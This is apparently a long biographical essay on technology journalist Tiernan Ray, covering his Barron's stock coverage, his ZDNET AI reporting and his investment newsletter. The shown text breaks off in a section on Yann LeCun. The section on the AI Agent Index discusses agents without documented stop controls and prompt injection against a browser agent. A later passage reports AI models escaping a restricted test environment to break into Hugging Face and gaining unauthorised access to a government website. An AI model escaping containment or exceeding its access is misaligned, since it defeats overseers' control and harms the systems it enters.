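# Tiernan Ray: a technology journalist's path from Barron's to AI reporting at ZDNET

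## Covering technology stocks at Barron's, 2005 to 2018

Tiernan Ray, an American journalist, spent thirteen years at Barron's, where he wrote about technology companies for readers deciding whether to own the shares. He has covered technology and business since 1994, according to his biography, *About Tiernan Ray*. He now writes about artificial intelligence for ZDNET, a business technology news site, and publishes his own investment newsletter, The Technology Letter. The Big Valley Marketing podcast episode *Tiernan Ray, ZDNet Senior Contributing Writer* introduced him by both jobs.

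Barron's is an American financial weekly that Clarence W. Barron founded in 1921 as a sister publication to The Wall Street Journal. Dow Jones still publishes it, and the encyclopedia entry *Barron's* puts its circulation in 2013 at about 305,000. Its readers want to know whether a company's shares are cheap, more than what its products do, and other outlets' summaries of the magazine reflect this. In the summer of 2017, the financial news site Benzinga summarised each weekend's issue under the heading "Picks And Pans", followed by company names. One July summary promised "an old-school chip stock poised to reward investors".

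Such judgements can make readers money, but they can also prove publicly wrong. After a Barron's cover story by Jacqueline Doherty argued that Google's share price might halve within a year, the price dropped. Talking Biz News' *Criticizing the Barron's piece on Google* reproduced a post in which Andrew Feinberg, a Kiplinger columnist, attacked the story but first conceded that the magazine had made him "a ton of money". The Columbia Journalism Review was more concerned about the story's effect than its argument. Doherty had listed reasons for a fall, including competition from Microsoft and Yahoo and fraudulent clicks on advertisements, but the Review thought the biggest threat to Google's shares that week was Barron's itself. It complained that market reporters "don't just write the news; they are the news". Ray had no part in that story, but he worked under the same conditions, and one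 of his own articles later moved a share price much further.

### Before Barron's

Ray is a native of New York City and a Princeton graduate. His early jobs involved both technology and finance. He worked for Bloomberg News and, according to a staff biography at SmartPlanet, for ComputerLetter, a newsletter on venture capital investments in technology. At SmartMoney, a personal finance magazine, he covered the internet's effect on household finances. He focused on the safety and service quality of online banking, which he also wrote about for The Wall Street Journal and The New York Times, according to *Barron's senior editor Ray is leaving* (Roush, 2018). He also wrote a book, *Teach Yourself e-Trading Today*.

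By the time Ray joined Barron's in 2005, he had written about investors in young technology companies and about ordinary customers who used the companies' technology for banking.

### A daily blog at a weekly magazine

Eric Savitz created the job most associated with Ray at Barron's. Savitz had joined Dow Jones as a copy editor in 1984 and moved to Barron's four years later. In 1995 he went to California to open the magazine's first Silicon Valley office, where he started a column on technology investing called "Plugged In", according to TIGER 21's *Eric Savitz*, a biography from a club for wealthy investors. Later, as West Coast editor, he wrote the Tech Trader column in the print magazine and Tech Trader Daily, a blog on the Barron's website. The blog was the magazine's first, according to Roush's *Barron's tech columnist Savitz is departing*.

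The blog was unusual for Barron's because it was free and open to comments from anyone, while the magazine charged for its website. Ray described this in a post for the blog's tenth anniversary, which Talking Biz News, a trade site about business journalism, excerpted. He wrote that Savitz had "fought hard for it" and had wanted to bring "some of the same Barron's logic" to the technology sector every day instead of once a week. In November 2010, Savitz left to run the San Francisco bureau of Forbes, and Ray took over the blog. Ray also wrote the weekly Tech Trader column.

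The anniversary post also reports totals of 34,582 posts and 182,925 comments over ten years. That is about nine and a half posts per calendar day, or nearly fourteen per day that the American stock market was open. Posts drew about five comments each on average.

These totals cover the whole blog, so they don't measure Ray's own output. Savitz wrote for it through the early years, and Ray conceded that by the anniversary the blog was "perhaps producing less than his prolific output on a daily basis". If Ray was right, and not just being polite to a man he called his mentor, the daily rate was somewhat below the ten-year average under Ray and somewhat above it under Savitz. The date of the anniversary has to be inferred from the two men's careers. Ray mentions that Savitz was working for Brunswick Group, a communications firm that Savitz joined after Forbes and left before 2019, and Ray had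 left Barron's by August 2018. The post therefore most likely dates from the mid-2010s, and the blog's launch from the mid-2000s.

Even at the reduced rate of fourteen posts in a seven-hour day, a single writer would have half an hour for each. In that time a writer can read a document and report its contents, but can rarely check whether they are true.

### Passing on what the analysts think

Reporting on analysts' notes, a staple of stock market coverage, fits that half hour well. Brokerage firms employ analysts who follow a handful of companies and send clients notes predicting, for example, that sales will beat or miss expectations, and explaining why. A journalist who gets hold of a note can publish its main claim within minutes. This is useful to shareholders, since the firm's clients have already seen the note and may be trading on it.

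The weakness showed up in two Barron's headlines, from November 2011 and December 2012, that Elmer-DeWitt (2012) compared in *The Apple semiconductor analyst who keeps crying wolf*. Both were based on predictions by Christopher Caso, who covered chip companies at the brokerage Susquehanna. Each time, Caso's sources among Apple's suppliers gave him signs that the company would sell fewer iPhones than Wall Street expected. The first prediction was badly wrong. Apple went on to report a quarter in which iPhone sales rose 128% from a year earlier.

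The second warning appeared thirteen months later, and Apple's shares traded lower for nearly the whole day while the wider market rose. Elmer-DeWitt took this as a sign that some traders believed Caso again. That is plausible, but the shares had already fallen by a quarter from that year's high, and one day's decline is weak evidence. When he wrote, no one could yet know whether the second forecast would fail like the first.

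Elmer-DeWitt names the analyst but not the Barron's writer, so neither headline can be attributed to Ray, although both appeared during his years on the blog. Whoever writes it, a post that relays a forecast accurately can still mislead a reader who doesn't know how the forecaster's last prediction turned out, and looking that up takes longer than writing the post. In this case, someone outside Barron's noticed the resemblance between the headlines: Horace Dediu, who ran the Apple analysis site Asymco.

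### The Veritone article

In August 2017, the magazine let Ray make his own case in an article about Veritone, a small company selling artificial intelligence software. The company had listed its shares that May at $15 each, and by the day before the article they had fallen more than 45% from that price.

The article also covered other companies. According to the summary in Fox Business' *Why Veritone Inc. Stock Popped Today*, Ray argued that Veritone, a small firm, could compete with the enormous computing power and data stores of Microsoft, Facebook and Google. It could gather many separate AI programs, or "engines", on one platform and combine the data that a growing list of customers brought with them. The company's figures gave this some support. At the end of June it had 38 customers, up from five a year earlier, and 69 engines from outside developers, up 19%.

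On the Monday after publication, the shares rose 49.3%, and Benzinga attributed the jump to the article by "Barron's tech trader Tiernan Ray". The shares kept climbing for about six weeks to nearly $75, roughly nine times the price before the article.

Ray was not responsible for all of that. Steve Symington, the Motley Fool writer whose pieces Fox Business carried, suspected that small investors had noticed the company and were buying in large numbers, and that there was probably also a short squeeze. Short-sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less. In a squeeze, the price rises instead, and they rush to buy as their losses mount, which drives the price up further. The first day's jump is good evidence of what a Barron's article could do, and much stronger evidence than the price six weeks later.

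On 27 September the short-seller Citron argued that Veritone "should trade right back to $20", and the shares lost more than 30% in a day. Two days later an analyst at Roth Capital defended the company, and they regained nearly 30%. Fox Business' *Why Veritone Inc. Stock Skyrocketed 27.5% Today* (2017) reported that the shares stood just below $38 by mid-October, after a one-day rise for which Symington could find no company news.

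A reader who bought at $8 and held on had more than quadrupled the money, while one who bought near the top on the same argument about engines and data had lost half. That argument gives a reason the business might grow, but a reader can't use it to judge whether $8 or $75 is a fair price for that growth. Symington, for example, thought Veritone was succeeding at what the Barron's article described, but still preferred to watch "from the sidelines" until the company had issued a few more quarterly reports.

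### Pretzels from Zebra

In about 2016, Ray ended an article on Zebra Technologies, a maker of barcode scanners and label printers, with a note saying what stocks he owned, if any, and who had paid for his trip. Readers have good reason to want such disclosures when an article can lift a share price by half in one day. Roush reprinted the note when Ray left the magazine.

Ray had travelled to Ronkonkoma, on Long Island, to talk to a man named Bianculli. He disclosed that Zebra had invited him and that Bianculli had given him "a bottle of water and a small bag of pretzels", but that the company had not paid his Long Island Rail Road fare. He had no investments connected with Zebra's shares and did not trade securities, in line with Dow Jones's guidelines for employees.

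The pretzels are a joke, but the note is more careful than it had to be. It separates the invitation from the fare. A reader might well care about the invitation even if the company didn't pay the fare, because a company that invites a reporter chooses the timing and the person he meets. Ray's disclosure about ownership also went beyond Zebra's shares. A writer who merely held no Zebra stock could still own a competitor's or buy some Zebra the week after, but a writer who trades no stocks can't do either. The note covers only one trip and doesn't show who paid for others.

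He kept to the same practice after the Dow Jones guidelines stopped applying to him. According to his SmartPlanet biography, which must date from around 2022 because it credits him with 28 years of covering technology, he has no direct investments in any securities. His only holding is a retirement account that Fidelity manages, spread over broad funds. Such funds usually include some technology companies, so his savings would depend partly on the sector's performance, but he could hardly profit from writing about any one firm.

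### Titles, dates and the departure

Sources disagree about Ray's title at Barron's. Roush called him a senior editor in a news report when he left, while a SmartPlanet biography, written some years later for a different employer, calls him "technology editor". "Senior editor" is the safer choice for his formal title. "Technology editor" may describe his subject, or he could have held both titles.

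The second disagreement is about how long he ran the blog. *About Tiernan Ray* describes him as the resident technology blogger and columnist at Barron's "for over a decade". He worked at Barron's for that long, but he ran Tech Trader Daily for less than eight years, from November 2010 to the summer of 2018. Before he took over, Savitz wrote both the blog and the column. Ray may have contributed posts while Savitz was in charge, in which case the phrase is imprecise rather than wrong.

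Roush reported Ray's departure on 2 August 2018. Ray thanked his colleagues by email for their support and added, "Wish me luck on the next adventure." Savitz returned to Barron's the following year after nine years away and soon resumed the Tech Trader column, according to SIFMA's *Eric J. Savitz*.

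## Moving to artificial intelligence and starting a newsletter

By November 2018, three months after leaving Barron's, Ray was writing about artificial intelligence for ZDNET. A blog repost from that month, *Ai* (2018), carries his byline on an article about a speech by Google software engineer Cliff Young at a computer chip conference.

For decades the chip industry had relied on Moore's Law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year and a half to two years. Young said this progress was slowing just as AI researchers wanted much more computing power. *Google explosive growth AI is changing the way of computing*, a summary of Ray's article published by the Dutch technology site Techzine, reports that the number of AI projects inside Google was doubling every year and a half. Google had responded by designing its own machine learning chip, the Tensor Processing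 Unit. It was already using the third version and had connected 1,024 of the chips into one machine.

Readers of Tech Trader Daily would have found most of this familiar. If AI needs specialised chips, that matters to anyone who owns shares in Intel, which sells general-purpose ones. But Ray no longer had to conclude with what a development meant for a company's shares.

### Six articles for Fortune

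In 2019 Ray also wrote for the business magazine Fortune. Fortune's *Tiernan Ray* lists six articles from March to December of that year. Judging by their headlines, all six are about AI or software that does similar work.

The first article, in March, was about using AI to find new uses for old drugs. This appeals to drug companies because an approved drug already has a safety record, so a second use may need less testing. In July he wrote about software that helps investors by reading "between the lines", and in September about startups that wanted to automate sales. The last article, in December, was about bias in hiring software. Software trained on a company's past hiring decisions can also learn the prejudices behind them.

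The August and November articles covered the chip startup Cerebras. Manufacturers normally print many copies of a chip on a silicon wafer, a disc about 30 centimetres across, and then cut them apart. Cerebras kept nearly the whole wafer as a single chip, which avoids much of the time and energy needed to move data between separate chips. But every wafer has flaws. Other manufacturers can throw away the bad chips, while Cerebras had to include spare circuits and route work around the damage.

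### How far chips explain the change

Chips link Ray's old subject to his new one. At Barron's, he had followed Nvidia, whose graphics chips became the standard hardware for AI. In a 2020 interview, he recalled looking at the company's valuation about five years earlier, while at Barron's, before it was clear how much its data centre business would gain from AI. Chips also remained central to his work on investments. 7investing's *Silicon Carbide, Quantum Computing, and Investing in Software Stocks with Tiernan Ray*, the description of a later podcast episode, names 28 companies, 13 of which design chips, manufacture them or supply chipmaking equipment.

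But only two of the six Fortune articles are about chips, and the one on hiring bias has nothing to do with them. Ray's 2017 article on Veritone was also about AI software and customers' data. Knowing the chip business probably helped him start quickly at ZDNET, but he had already begun writing about AI through other subjects.

Ray has said little about why he changed subject. Simon Erickson, founder of the investment advice company 7investing, interviewed him in 2020, and Bailey (2020) introduced the interview in *The Most Important Trends in Technology with Tiernan Ray*. When Erickson asked what was most interesting in technology, Ray called the AI work he was covering for ZDNET "fascinating", especially where it met cloud computing. He didn't say whether he had chosen the subject or ZDNET had asked him to cover it.

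### Contributing to ZDNET

Big Valley Marketing lists Ray as a senior contributing writer at ZDNET, and *About Tiernan Ray* describes his AI writing there as weekly. Contributing writers are often freelancers, which would fit with his running a second publication.

ZDNET has changed hands repeatedly during Ray's time there. CBS Corporation owned the site when he started. CBS merged with Viacom in 2019, and the combined company sold ZDNET to Red Ventures, a media and marketing company, in September 2020. ZDNET laid off 35% of its staff in March 2023. The following year Ziff Davis, which had founded the brand in 1991, bought it back. Ray was still writing for the site in February 2026.

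His subjects there have included company earnings and research. Prowly's *Tiernan Ray*, an entry in a database that helps publicists find journalists, lists eleven articles from the second half of 2025. Ten are about AI, and the other is about a $2,000 camera.

Several of the ten articles draw on academic research, including one on doctors who rely too heavily on AI and another on patients who trust its medical advice even when it is wrong. For others, he tried a product himself. He worked on a business plan with ChatGPT and had to watch closely for errors. When he asked OpenAI's customer support bot a simple question, it described features that the company's app didn't have. An article on Nvidia's $5 billion investment in Intel is closest to his work at Barron's, though its headline was about what the deal meant for businesses that use AI, not for shareholders.

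Eight of the ten AI headlines are about a failure or a danger. They aren't a fair measure of Ray's opinions, because editors often write headlines and alarming ones attract readers. Still, they are much less optimistic than the Veritone article.

### The Technology Letter

Ray writes a newsletter for investors as a separate job. He had started it by 24 September 2020, when Erickson recorded the interview. Bailey called it his "latest newsletter", which suggests it was fairly new.

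The Technology Letter's website has a public section with interviews, a podcast with a full transcript and a selection of articles about stocks. Ray seems to move some articles there after they appear elsewhere on the site. In autumn 2025, he posted a link to an article on quantum computing, then posted it again with a new address in the public section. Subscribers had presumably been able to read it first.

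Much of the newsletter resembles the old Barron's blog. One article begins with two analysts' notes praising ASML, a Dutch company whose machines use light to print circuits on silicon wafers. The analysts argued that chips were getting harder to make, which is good for a company that sells the equipment. Ray added that he could see no news event behind the notes, just "a spontaneous rush to endorse a good company's stock". Readers might otherwise assume that two analysts who publish in the same week have learned something new.

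Other articles use his own figures. In one, Ray compared 161 software stocks and found that many had become cheaper even though their prices had risen an average of eight percent since the start of the year. To measure this, he divided each company's enterprise value by the revenue that analysts expected over the next twelve months. Enterprise value is the value of all the company's shares plus its long-term debt, minus its cash and long-term investments.

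Suppose a company has an enterprise value of $1,000 million and expected revenue of $100 million, a ratio of ten. If its enterprise value rises by 8% to $1,080 million while expected revenue rises to $120 million, the ratio falls to nine. A buyer now pays more for each share but less for each dollar of expected sales. Those sales are still a forecast, though, and if analysts have been too hopeful, the stock only looks cheaper.

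Ray applied the same kind of measure to Nvidia in the 2020 interview. He said the stock was priced at about 15 times expected revenue, whereas leading technology stocks had traded at four or five times revenue a couple of years earlier. "I think it's pricey now," he said. He allowed that Nvidia's planned purchase of the chip designer ARM might justify the price by putting its technology into far more devices, but he also expected "a really thorny antitrust issue", because ARM supplied designs to Nvidia's competitors.

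He was right about the purchase, which Nvidia abandoned in February 2022 after regulators objected, but the stock turned out to be a bargain. Nvidia was worth about $300 billion when he assessed it, and its value passed $5 trillion in October 2025 without ARM. Ray understood the business well, but he judged the stock by what investors had paid in the past, which gave him no way to foresee how fast AI would increase Nvidia's sales.

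Erickson also asked Ray whether he was more optimistic about satellite internet or quantum computing over the next five years. Ray chose quantum computing because academics had studied it for decades, whereas each satellite company was building its own network and hoping to win. Almost exactly five years later, The Technology Letter posted on Bluesky that what quantum computing needs is "almost entirely in PowerPoint at this time". By then the satellite service Starlink had millions of customers. Decades of research had identified the problems in quantum computing, but engineers were not necessarily close to solving them. To Ray's credit, he headlined the later article "Not even close" and didn't defend his earlier choice.

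### Interviews with chief executives

Ray often uses a chief executive's words as the headline or introduction to an interview. Jay Chaudhry of the security company Zscaler compared its product to a "smart switchboard". Traditional network security protects a company's whole network, and someone who gets in may be able to reach much of it. Zscaler instead connects one party to another, so users reach only the programs they need. The head of Samsara, which sells tracking equipment and software for vehicle fleets, said the company will build something new when it could also be relevant to thousands of other customers.

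These interviews help investors understand how a company expects to make money. They also let executives promote the company, and executives don't usually volunteer the best reason to sell its shares.

Ray's reporting on Enovix, which is developing a new kind of lithium-ion battery, shows how he handles this. The company's chief executive told him that investors were betting "that these guys will execute". In a separate article, Ray reported that the shares had fallen more than 12% in a day after Enovix said it would shift some of its manufacturing focus from California to Malaysia. He thought the change "may not be as dire" as investors feared, but noted that Enovix was basically a startup with plenty of challenges. The investors also had reason to be concerned, because a change in where the batteries will be made matters if they are betting on managers to carry out their plans.

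### What a 21% rise means

The TL20 is the newsletter's list of technology stocks that Ray considers worth a look, including ASML. The public section doesn't give the criteria for inclusion, so an outsider can't tell how much Ray relies on a formula and how much on his own judgement. He revises the list from time to time, which he calls rebalancing.

In autumn 2025 The Technology Letter announced on Bluesky that the TL20 stocks had risen by an average of 21% since the September rebalancing. The post is undated, but it appeared between posts on Netflix and Tesla, which published their quarterly results on 21 and 22 October. The gain therefore probably took three to seven weeks, depending on when in September Ray revised the list.

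If the list contains twenty stocks, as its name suggests, a reader who put $1,000 into each on the day of the rebalancing would have had $24,200 by the time of the post, before trading costs and taxes. That is an excellent result for a few weeks, but a reader would need to know several things besides the average to judge Ray's choices.

Judging Ray's list requires knowing how other technology shares did over the same weeks. If they rose by 15%, his list did six percentage points better. If they rose by 25%, a reader would have earned more by buying all of them.

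The average also doesn't show how much the stocks differed. It would be 21% if all twenty rose by 21%, or if four doubled and the other sixteen gained 1.25% each. In the second case, a reader who picked five of the stocks at random would have had more than one chance in four of missing all four that doubled and gaining only 1.25%.

Measuring from the latest rebalancing also leaves out the list's performance before September, including losses on any stocks that Ray then removed. A fairer record would cover the whole life of the list and include removed stocks up to the day they left.

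Ray used the figure to warn readers that stocks that rise that much in a few weeks can also fall quickly, rather than to advertise the gain. His post said there was "no reason to panic", but that it was "good to understand the elevated risk".

### Covering the same companies twice

Ray covers AI companies as news for ZDNET and as possible investments for subscribers to his newsletter. According to his SmartPlanet biography, he owns no shares in them directly, so he would avoid the most obvious conflict of interest.

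Ray owns none of the stocks in the TL20, but he still benefits when they rise, because subscribers are more likely to keep his newsletter if the TL20 does well. A favourable ZDNET article about demand for AI chips could help ASML, for example, though the company is so large that one article would hardly move its share price. The risk is greater with small companies such as Veritone, whose shares jumped 49% after his Barron's article.

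He also depends on companies for information. In the 2020 interview he recommended two small suppliers of wireless and fibre-optic equipment, Cambium and Clearfield, as "excellent companies". His evidence that demand was growing came from the companies themselves, and both stood to gain if investors believed it.

His published work offers some reassurance. In October 2025 he asked whether readers could believe ASML's chief executive about future AI orders, although ASML had been on his stock list. He also asked how much of Nvidia's claimed half a trillion dollars in orders depended on "OpenAI's unfunded promises". Someone trying to talk up AI shares would be unlikely to ask either question. But sceptical articles are also useful to investors, so they don't remove his interest in having readers trust the list.

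Nvidia's company blog has an author profile, *Tiernan Ray*, which probably dates from about 2018 because it credits him with over 24 years of covering technology. It lists no articles, so it isn't evidence that he wrote for Nvidia or that the company paid him.

A line of disclosure in each ZDNET article that discusses a company on the TL20 would deal with much of the remaining problem. His statement on investments is no substitute. It covers what he doesn't own, but the biography it appears in never mentions The Technology Letter.

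## Turning an AI research paper into a news article

Several of Ray's ZDNET articles start from a research paper that few of the site's readers would open. He picks out the results that matter to a business, quotes the researchers and finishes with his own view. Readers can compare *AI agents are fast, loose and out of control, MIT study finds* (2026) with the paper it is based on, which is public.

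*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI agents, programs that use outside tools to carry out several steps towards a goal by themselves. It started with 95 candidates and kept 30 that the public could use without programming skills. Twelve are chatbots with tools attached, such as ChatGPT Agent. Five operate a web browser, and 13 automate office work for companies.

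For each agent, the researchers tried to fill in 45 fields, such as who develops it, whether it asks permission before acting and whether an outside firm has tested its safety. That makes 1,350 entries. They relied on websites, manuals, demonstrations and published papers, and ran no experiments. They wrote "None found" where they found no public information and "None" where they had confirmed that a feature didn't exist. The distinction matters because a company can build an off switch without documenting it.

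### The news hook

Ray opened with the news that week that OpenAI had hired Peter Steinberger (spelled "Steinberg" in the article), the creator of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that could send and receive email for its user. OpenClaw also had security flaws that could let an attacker take over the user's computer. Ray then used the survey to explain a technology that many people were excited about but few understood.

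This shows readers why the subject matters now, but OpenClaw isn't one of the 30 agents. The researchers' information ends on 31 December 2025, and they mention OpenClaw only in passing, as a later cause of concern. Ray didn't give the cut-off date, but Gizmodo noted under the headline of *New Research Shows AI Agents Are Running Wild Online* that the research came before OpenClaw.

### What the survey found

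Most of Ray's figures match the paper. He reported that 12 of the 30 agents either don't monitor usage or only alert customers who have hit the rate limit, a cap on how much a customer can use in a given period. Some of the 12 therefore do offer a little monitoring. Ray added that a company can't budget for an agent if it can't see how much computing the agent consumes. The researchers didn't spell out this point, which a business reader would want to know.

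Another version of the article's opening, quoted in *MIT*, a post on the research blog beSpacific, makes the broader claim that the "vast majority" of agents disclose nothing about safety testing. This is fair, because the developers of 25 of the 30 agents publish no internal safety results, and the researchers found no information about outside testing for 23.

The other claim is that "many systems" have no documented way to shut down a rogue agent. The researchers counted four: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and the agents that customers build with software from the German company n8n. Twenty agents have a documented way to pause or stop them. Even if the remaining six had none, the total without one would be ten of the 30. Ray did name the four in the body of the article, so those companies' customers would know what to ask.

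He also wrote that across eight categories of disclosure, most agents offer no information for most categories. Those categories cover only safety, evaluation and social impact, where Staufer and colleagues found 133 of 240 entries empty, or 55%. Across all 45 fields, fewer than 15% were empty. Ray understated the finding by leaving out the overall figure. Developers document most things about their agents, so it is harder to excuse the gaps on safety as a general neglect of paperwork.

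### From "none found" to "none"

Ray told readers that the study was based on public documents, not tests of the agents. He was more careful than Gizmodo, which referred to "the bots tested", but in several sentences he went beyond the limit he had described.

For example, before naming the four agents, Ray wrote that some tools "offer no way to stop a given agent from running", but the researchers he then quoted wrote only that they "lack documented stop options". He did something similar with execution traces, the records of each step an agent takes. The researchers couldn't tell from public information whether many of the office agents keep such records. Ray took this to mean that "there is no clear ability to track" what an agent is doing. He didn't mention that ten of the 30 agents show users detailed traces and six more show a summary of their reasoning.

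The most serious case is Ray's treatment of Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent from the AI search company Perplexity. The researchers wrote that they "found no" safety evaluations specific to the agent, but Ray wrote that Comet "has" none. He then quoted them as writing that Perplexity "[…] has not documented safety evaluation methodology or results for Comet". The ellipsis replaced their statement that the company "has published research on prompt injection mitigation".

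The main known danger for a browser agent is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Perplexity's research on the problem is the only point in the sentence that favours the company, though it doesn't show that Comet is safe. Ray cut the mention of it just after writing that Comet "sounds like a security disaster". The next passage he quoted does mention "prompt-injection mitigations", so an attentive reader could have guessed that Perplexity had done something about the problem.

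Comet was one of three agents that the researchers described at length. Ray presented ChatGPT Agent as their positive example, Comet as a bad one and HubSpot's Breeze as a mixture. The researchers had written that the three descriptions were "not endorsements or critiques", so these judgments are Ray's own. The first two are defensible, because ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive steps such as a purchase, while Comet goes ahead once it has been given a task. He was harsher on Breeze than the evidence supports. He wrote that HubSpot "offers nothing when it comes to security testing", then reported that an outside firm had tested the agents and that HubSpot hadn't published the results. He also left out that Breeze works mainly inside a company's own databases, which limits the damage it can do elsewhere.

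Ray made one technical mistake when he described responding to a website's robots.txt file as a way for an agent to identify itself. Website owners use that file to tell automated programs which pages to leave alone, and a program can obey it without revealing what it is. An agent can identify itself with a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software making a request. Seven of the 30 agents have published strings and network addresses that a website can check. Six send strings that resemble those of Google's Chrome browser, so their visits look like a person's. Unlike the rest, ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, which makes them much harder to fake.

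Near the end, Ray wrote that the report doesn't examine "incidents in the wild", which is only partly true. The researchers didn't study what happened to customers when agents went wrong, but they recorded known incidents or security concerns for five agents and described how security researchers had found in 2025 that malicious web pages could give Comet commands.

### Replies and corrections

The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 23% responded, and the comments were substantive for only four of the 30 agents. Ray reported three. He also gave the report's title as "The 2025 AI Index: Documenting Sociotechnical Features of Deployed Agentic AI Systems", with "AI Index" in place of "AI Agent Index" and "Sociotechnical Features" in place of "Technical and Safety Features". He may have worked from an earlier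 draft, which would explain both differences. The missing word "Agent" could still send a reader to the wrong document, since Stanford University publishes a well-known annual report called the AI Index.

Perplexity, OpenAI and IBM objected after the article appeared, and ZDNET added their replies. IBM's dispute should be the easiest to settle, because IBM only has to point to public instructions for stopping a watsonx agent. Perplexity had grounds to complain about the shortened quotation. OpenAI had less reason to object, since its agent came out best of the three that Ray discussed at length. People who read the article elsewhere may never see the replies. A blog copy dated 21 February, for example, has none of them.

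The industry looks no more open after corrections to the survey. The first version of the paper listed 198 empty fields out of 1,350. The AI Agent Index website, now labelled "Updated 2025 Edition", lists 227. In a later version of the paper, prepared for a conference in June 2026, Staufer and colleagues raised the number of empty safety fields from 133 to 135.

ZDNET's article also disclosed that its owner, Ziff Davis, is suing OpenAI. Ziff Davis filed the suit in April 2025 and accuses OpenAI of infringing its copyrights. Readers should know this when weighing ZDNET's judgement of an OpenAI product, though here the judgement was favourable.

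### "MIT study" and "out of control"

Only two of the paper's nine authors, Pinar Ozisik and Stephen Casper, work at MIT. Leon Staufer, who led the project, is at the University of Cambridge. Calling it an "MIT study" has some basis, since Casper was one of the two senior authors and the index is hosted on an MIT website, but it gives one famous university most of the credit. Ray named Staufer and Cambridge in the text, while Gizmodo credited MIT throughout.

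"Out of control" is a bigger stretch. The researchers surveyed documents, so they could tell whether a company had explained its controls, but not whether its agents had escaped them. They did find that some agents leave users little control. They graded autonomy from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user only watches. Browser agents operate at levels 4 and 5, and Comet users can't easily step in before the agent finishes a task. Chat agents mostly stay between levels 1 and 3, and some wait for the user after each set of actions.

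Later events fit the headline better than the survey did. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had got out of a restricted environment during a cybersecurity test, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Inadequate monitoring of the software's activity contributed to the incident. In September it emerged that another internal OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website in June. Neither model was the kind of product the index covers. Staufer and colleagues had warned that systems inside the leading AI companies were "much more opaque" than the public ones.

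### Whose job it is to fix the gaps

Ray's last paragraphs are opinion. He argued that because development teams make agents, the responsibility for documenting, auditing and controlling them "rests squarely with" OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Perplexity and other developers. If the companies don't close the gaps, he wrote, they will "face regulation down the road".

Staufer and colleagues thought responsibility was much harder to assign. Most agents run on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A second company often builds the agent around the model, and a third sets it up with access to its own files and customers. Safety-testing the model alone can't show what the agent will do with that access, and the company that sets it up may know little about the model. The researchers concluded that "no single entity bears clear responsibility" and called for the companies involved to share more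 information and more of the risk.

Ray's answer is easier to act on. A customer who buys one of HubSpot's Breeze agents needs someone to call when it goes wrong, and HubSpot is better placed than the customer to question OpenAI, whose models Breeze uses. But his list includes both companies that make models and a company that builds products on them, and they can't all fix the same things. The prediction about regulation is also his own. The researchers wrote only that agents would remain hard to document without reporting requirements or a large, coordinated industry effort.

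### Whether AI is "reasoning"

In 2025, Ray wrote about a study of chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a language model writes out before its answer. According to the headline, AI is "not 'reasoning' at all". The study, *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), was by Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues at Arizona State University. They suspected that a model produces these steps by imitating the worked answers it was trained on. If so, the steps should become unreliable when a problem differs from those in its training data.

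This is hard to test on a commercial chatbot, because outsiders don't know what was in its training data and so can't be sure that a problem is new to it. Zhao and colleagues therefore built an artificial environment called DataAlchemy and trained language models in it from scratch. They could then vary the task, the length of the problem or the format of the question, and know how far each test was from the training data. Suppose a model has learned to move each letter of a four-letter word one place along the alphabet. A tester could ask it to reverse the word instead, give it a six-letter word, or phrase the same request in an unfamiliar way.

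Chain of thought worked on problems like those in the training data and failed as the problems became less similar. The researchers concluded that it is "a brittle mirage" beyond the training data.

That is good evidence about the models they trained, and a useful warning that fluent steps don't guarantee a sound answer. But it doesn't support a headline about AI in general. A model trained only on a few artificial tasks has little to draw on for a new one, while a commercial model has learned from a vast range of problems and methods. Failing on unfamiliar problems also doesn't prove that a model isn't reasoning on familiar ones, since people who can solve a four-step puzzle often fail at a longer one.

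Readers already had reason to doubt the headline when it appeared. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, on problems written for that year's contest. By the summer of 2026, professional mathematicians were also discussing AI's ability to do their own work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a lecture in which Terence Tao described a shift from scarce proofs to abundant ones. It also quotes Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 Fields medalist, who expected AI to be better than mathematicians at research "very shortly".

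A model can't copy the answer to a newly written problem. It can recombine methods learned from older proofs, but mathematicians do that too and call it reasoning. The Arizona State results still hold for the models in the experiment, but "not 'reasoning' at all" is wrong as a description of AI today.

### A forecast reported as fact

Ray's other headline from 2025, "AI has grown beyond human knowledge, says Google's DeepMind unit", erred in the opposite direction. The April article was about "Welcome to the Era of Experience", a paper by David Silver and Richard Sutton. Silver led the team behind AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players. Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards.

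Silver and Sutton mostly described what they thought should happen next. They argued that a model trained on human writing will struggle to discover things people don't already know, and that future agents should learn from the results of their own actions over months or years. A health agent, for example, could be rewarded when its user's sleep and heart rate improve, instead of when a person likes the sound of its advice.

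The two researchers did have examples of AI going beyond what people had taught it. DeepMind's AlphaProof started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and generated roughly 100 million more by working with software that checks each step. But success in formal mathematics, where a computer can check every answer, didn't mean that AI in general had outgrown human knowledge in April 2025. The headline also presented the researchers' argument as the position of a Google division.

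Someone who read only the two headlines would have thought in April that AI had grown beyond human knowledge, and later that year that it wasn't reasoning at all.

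## Interviewing Yann LeCun and printing his critics' replies

In his long interviews with scientists, Ray prints a transcript below his summary so readers can check the summary and headline against it. In September 2022 he interviewed Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, over Zoom. LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for his work on neural networks, the programs behind most modern AI. He told Ray that much of his field was heading in the wrong direction, and he was rude about two of his critics. Both replied, and Ray included their replies in the published interview, ZDNET's *Meta's AI guru LeCun*.

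### A machine that learns by watching

That June, LeCun had posted a position paper called "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" on OpenReview, a website where researchers comment on each other's work. He asked how a machine could learn about the world mostly by observing it, as babies and animals do.

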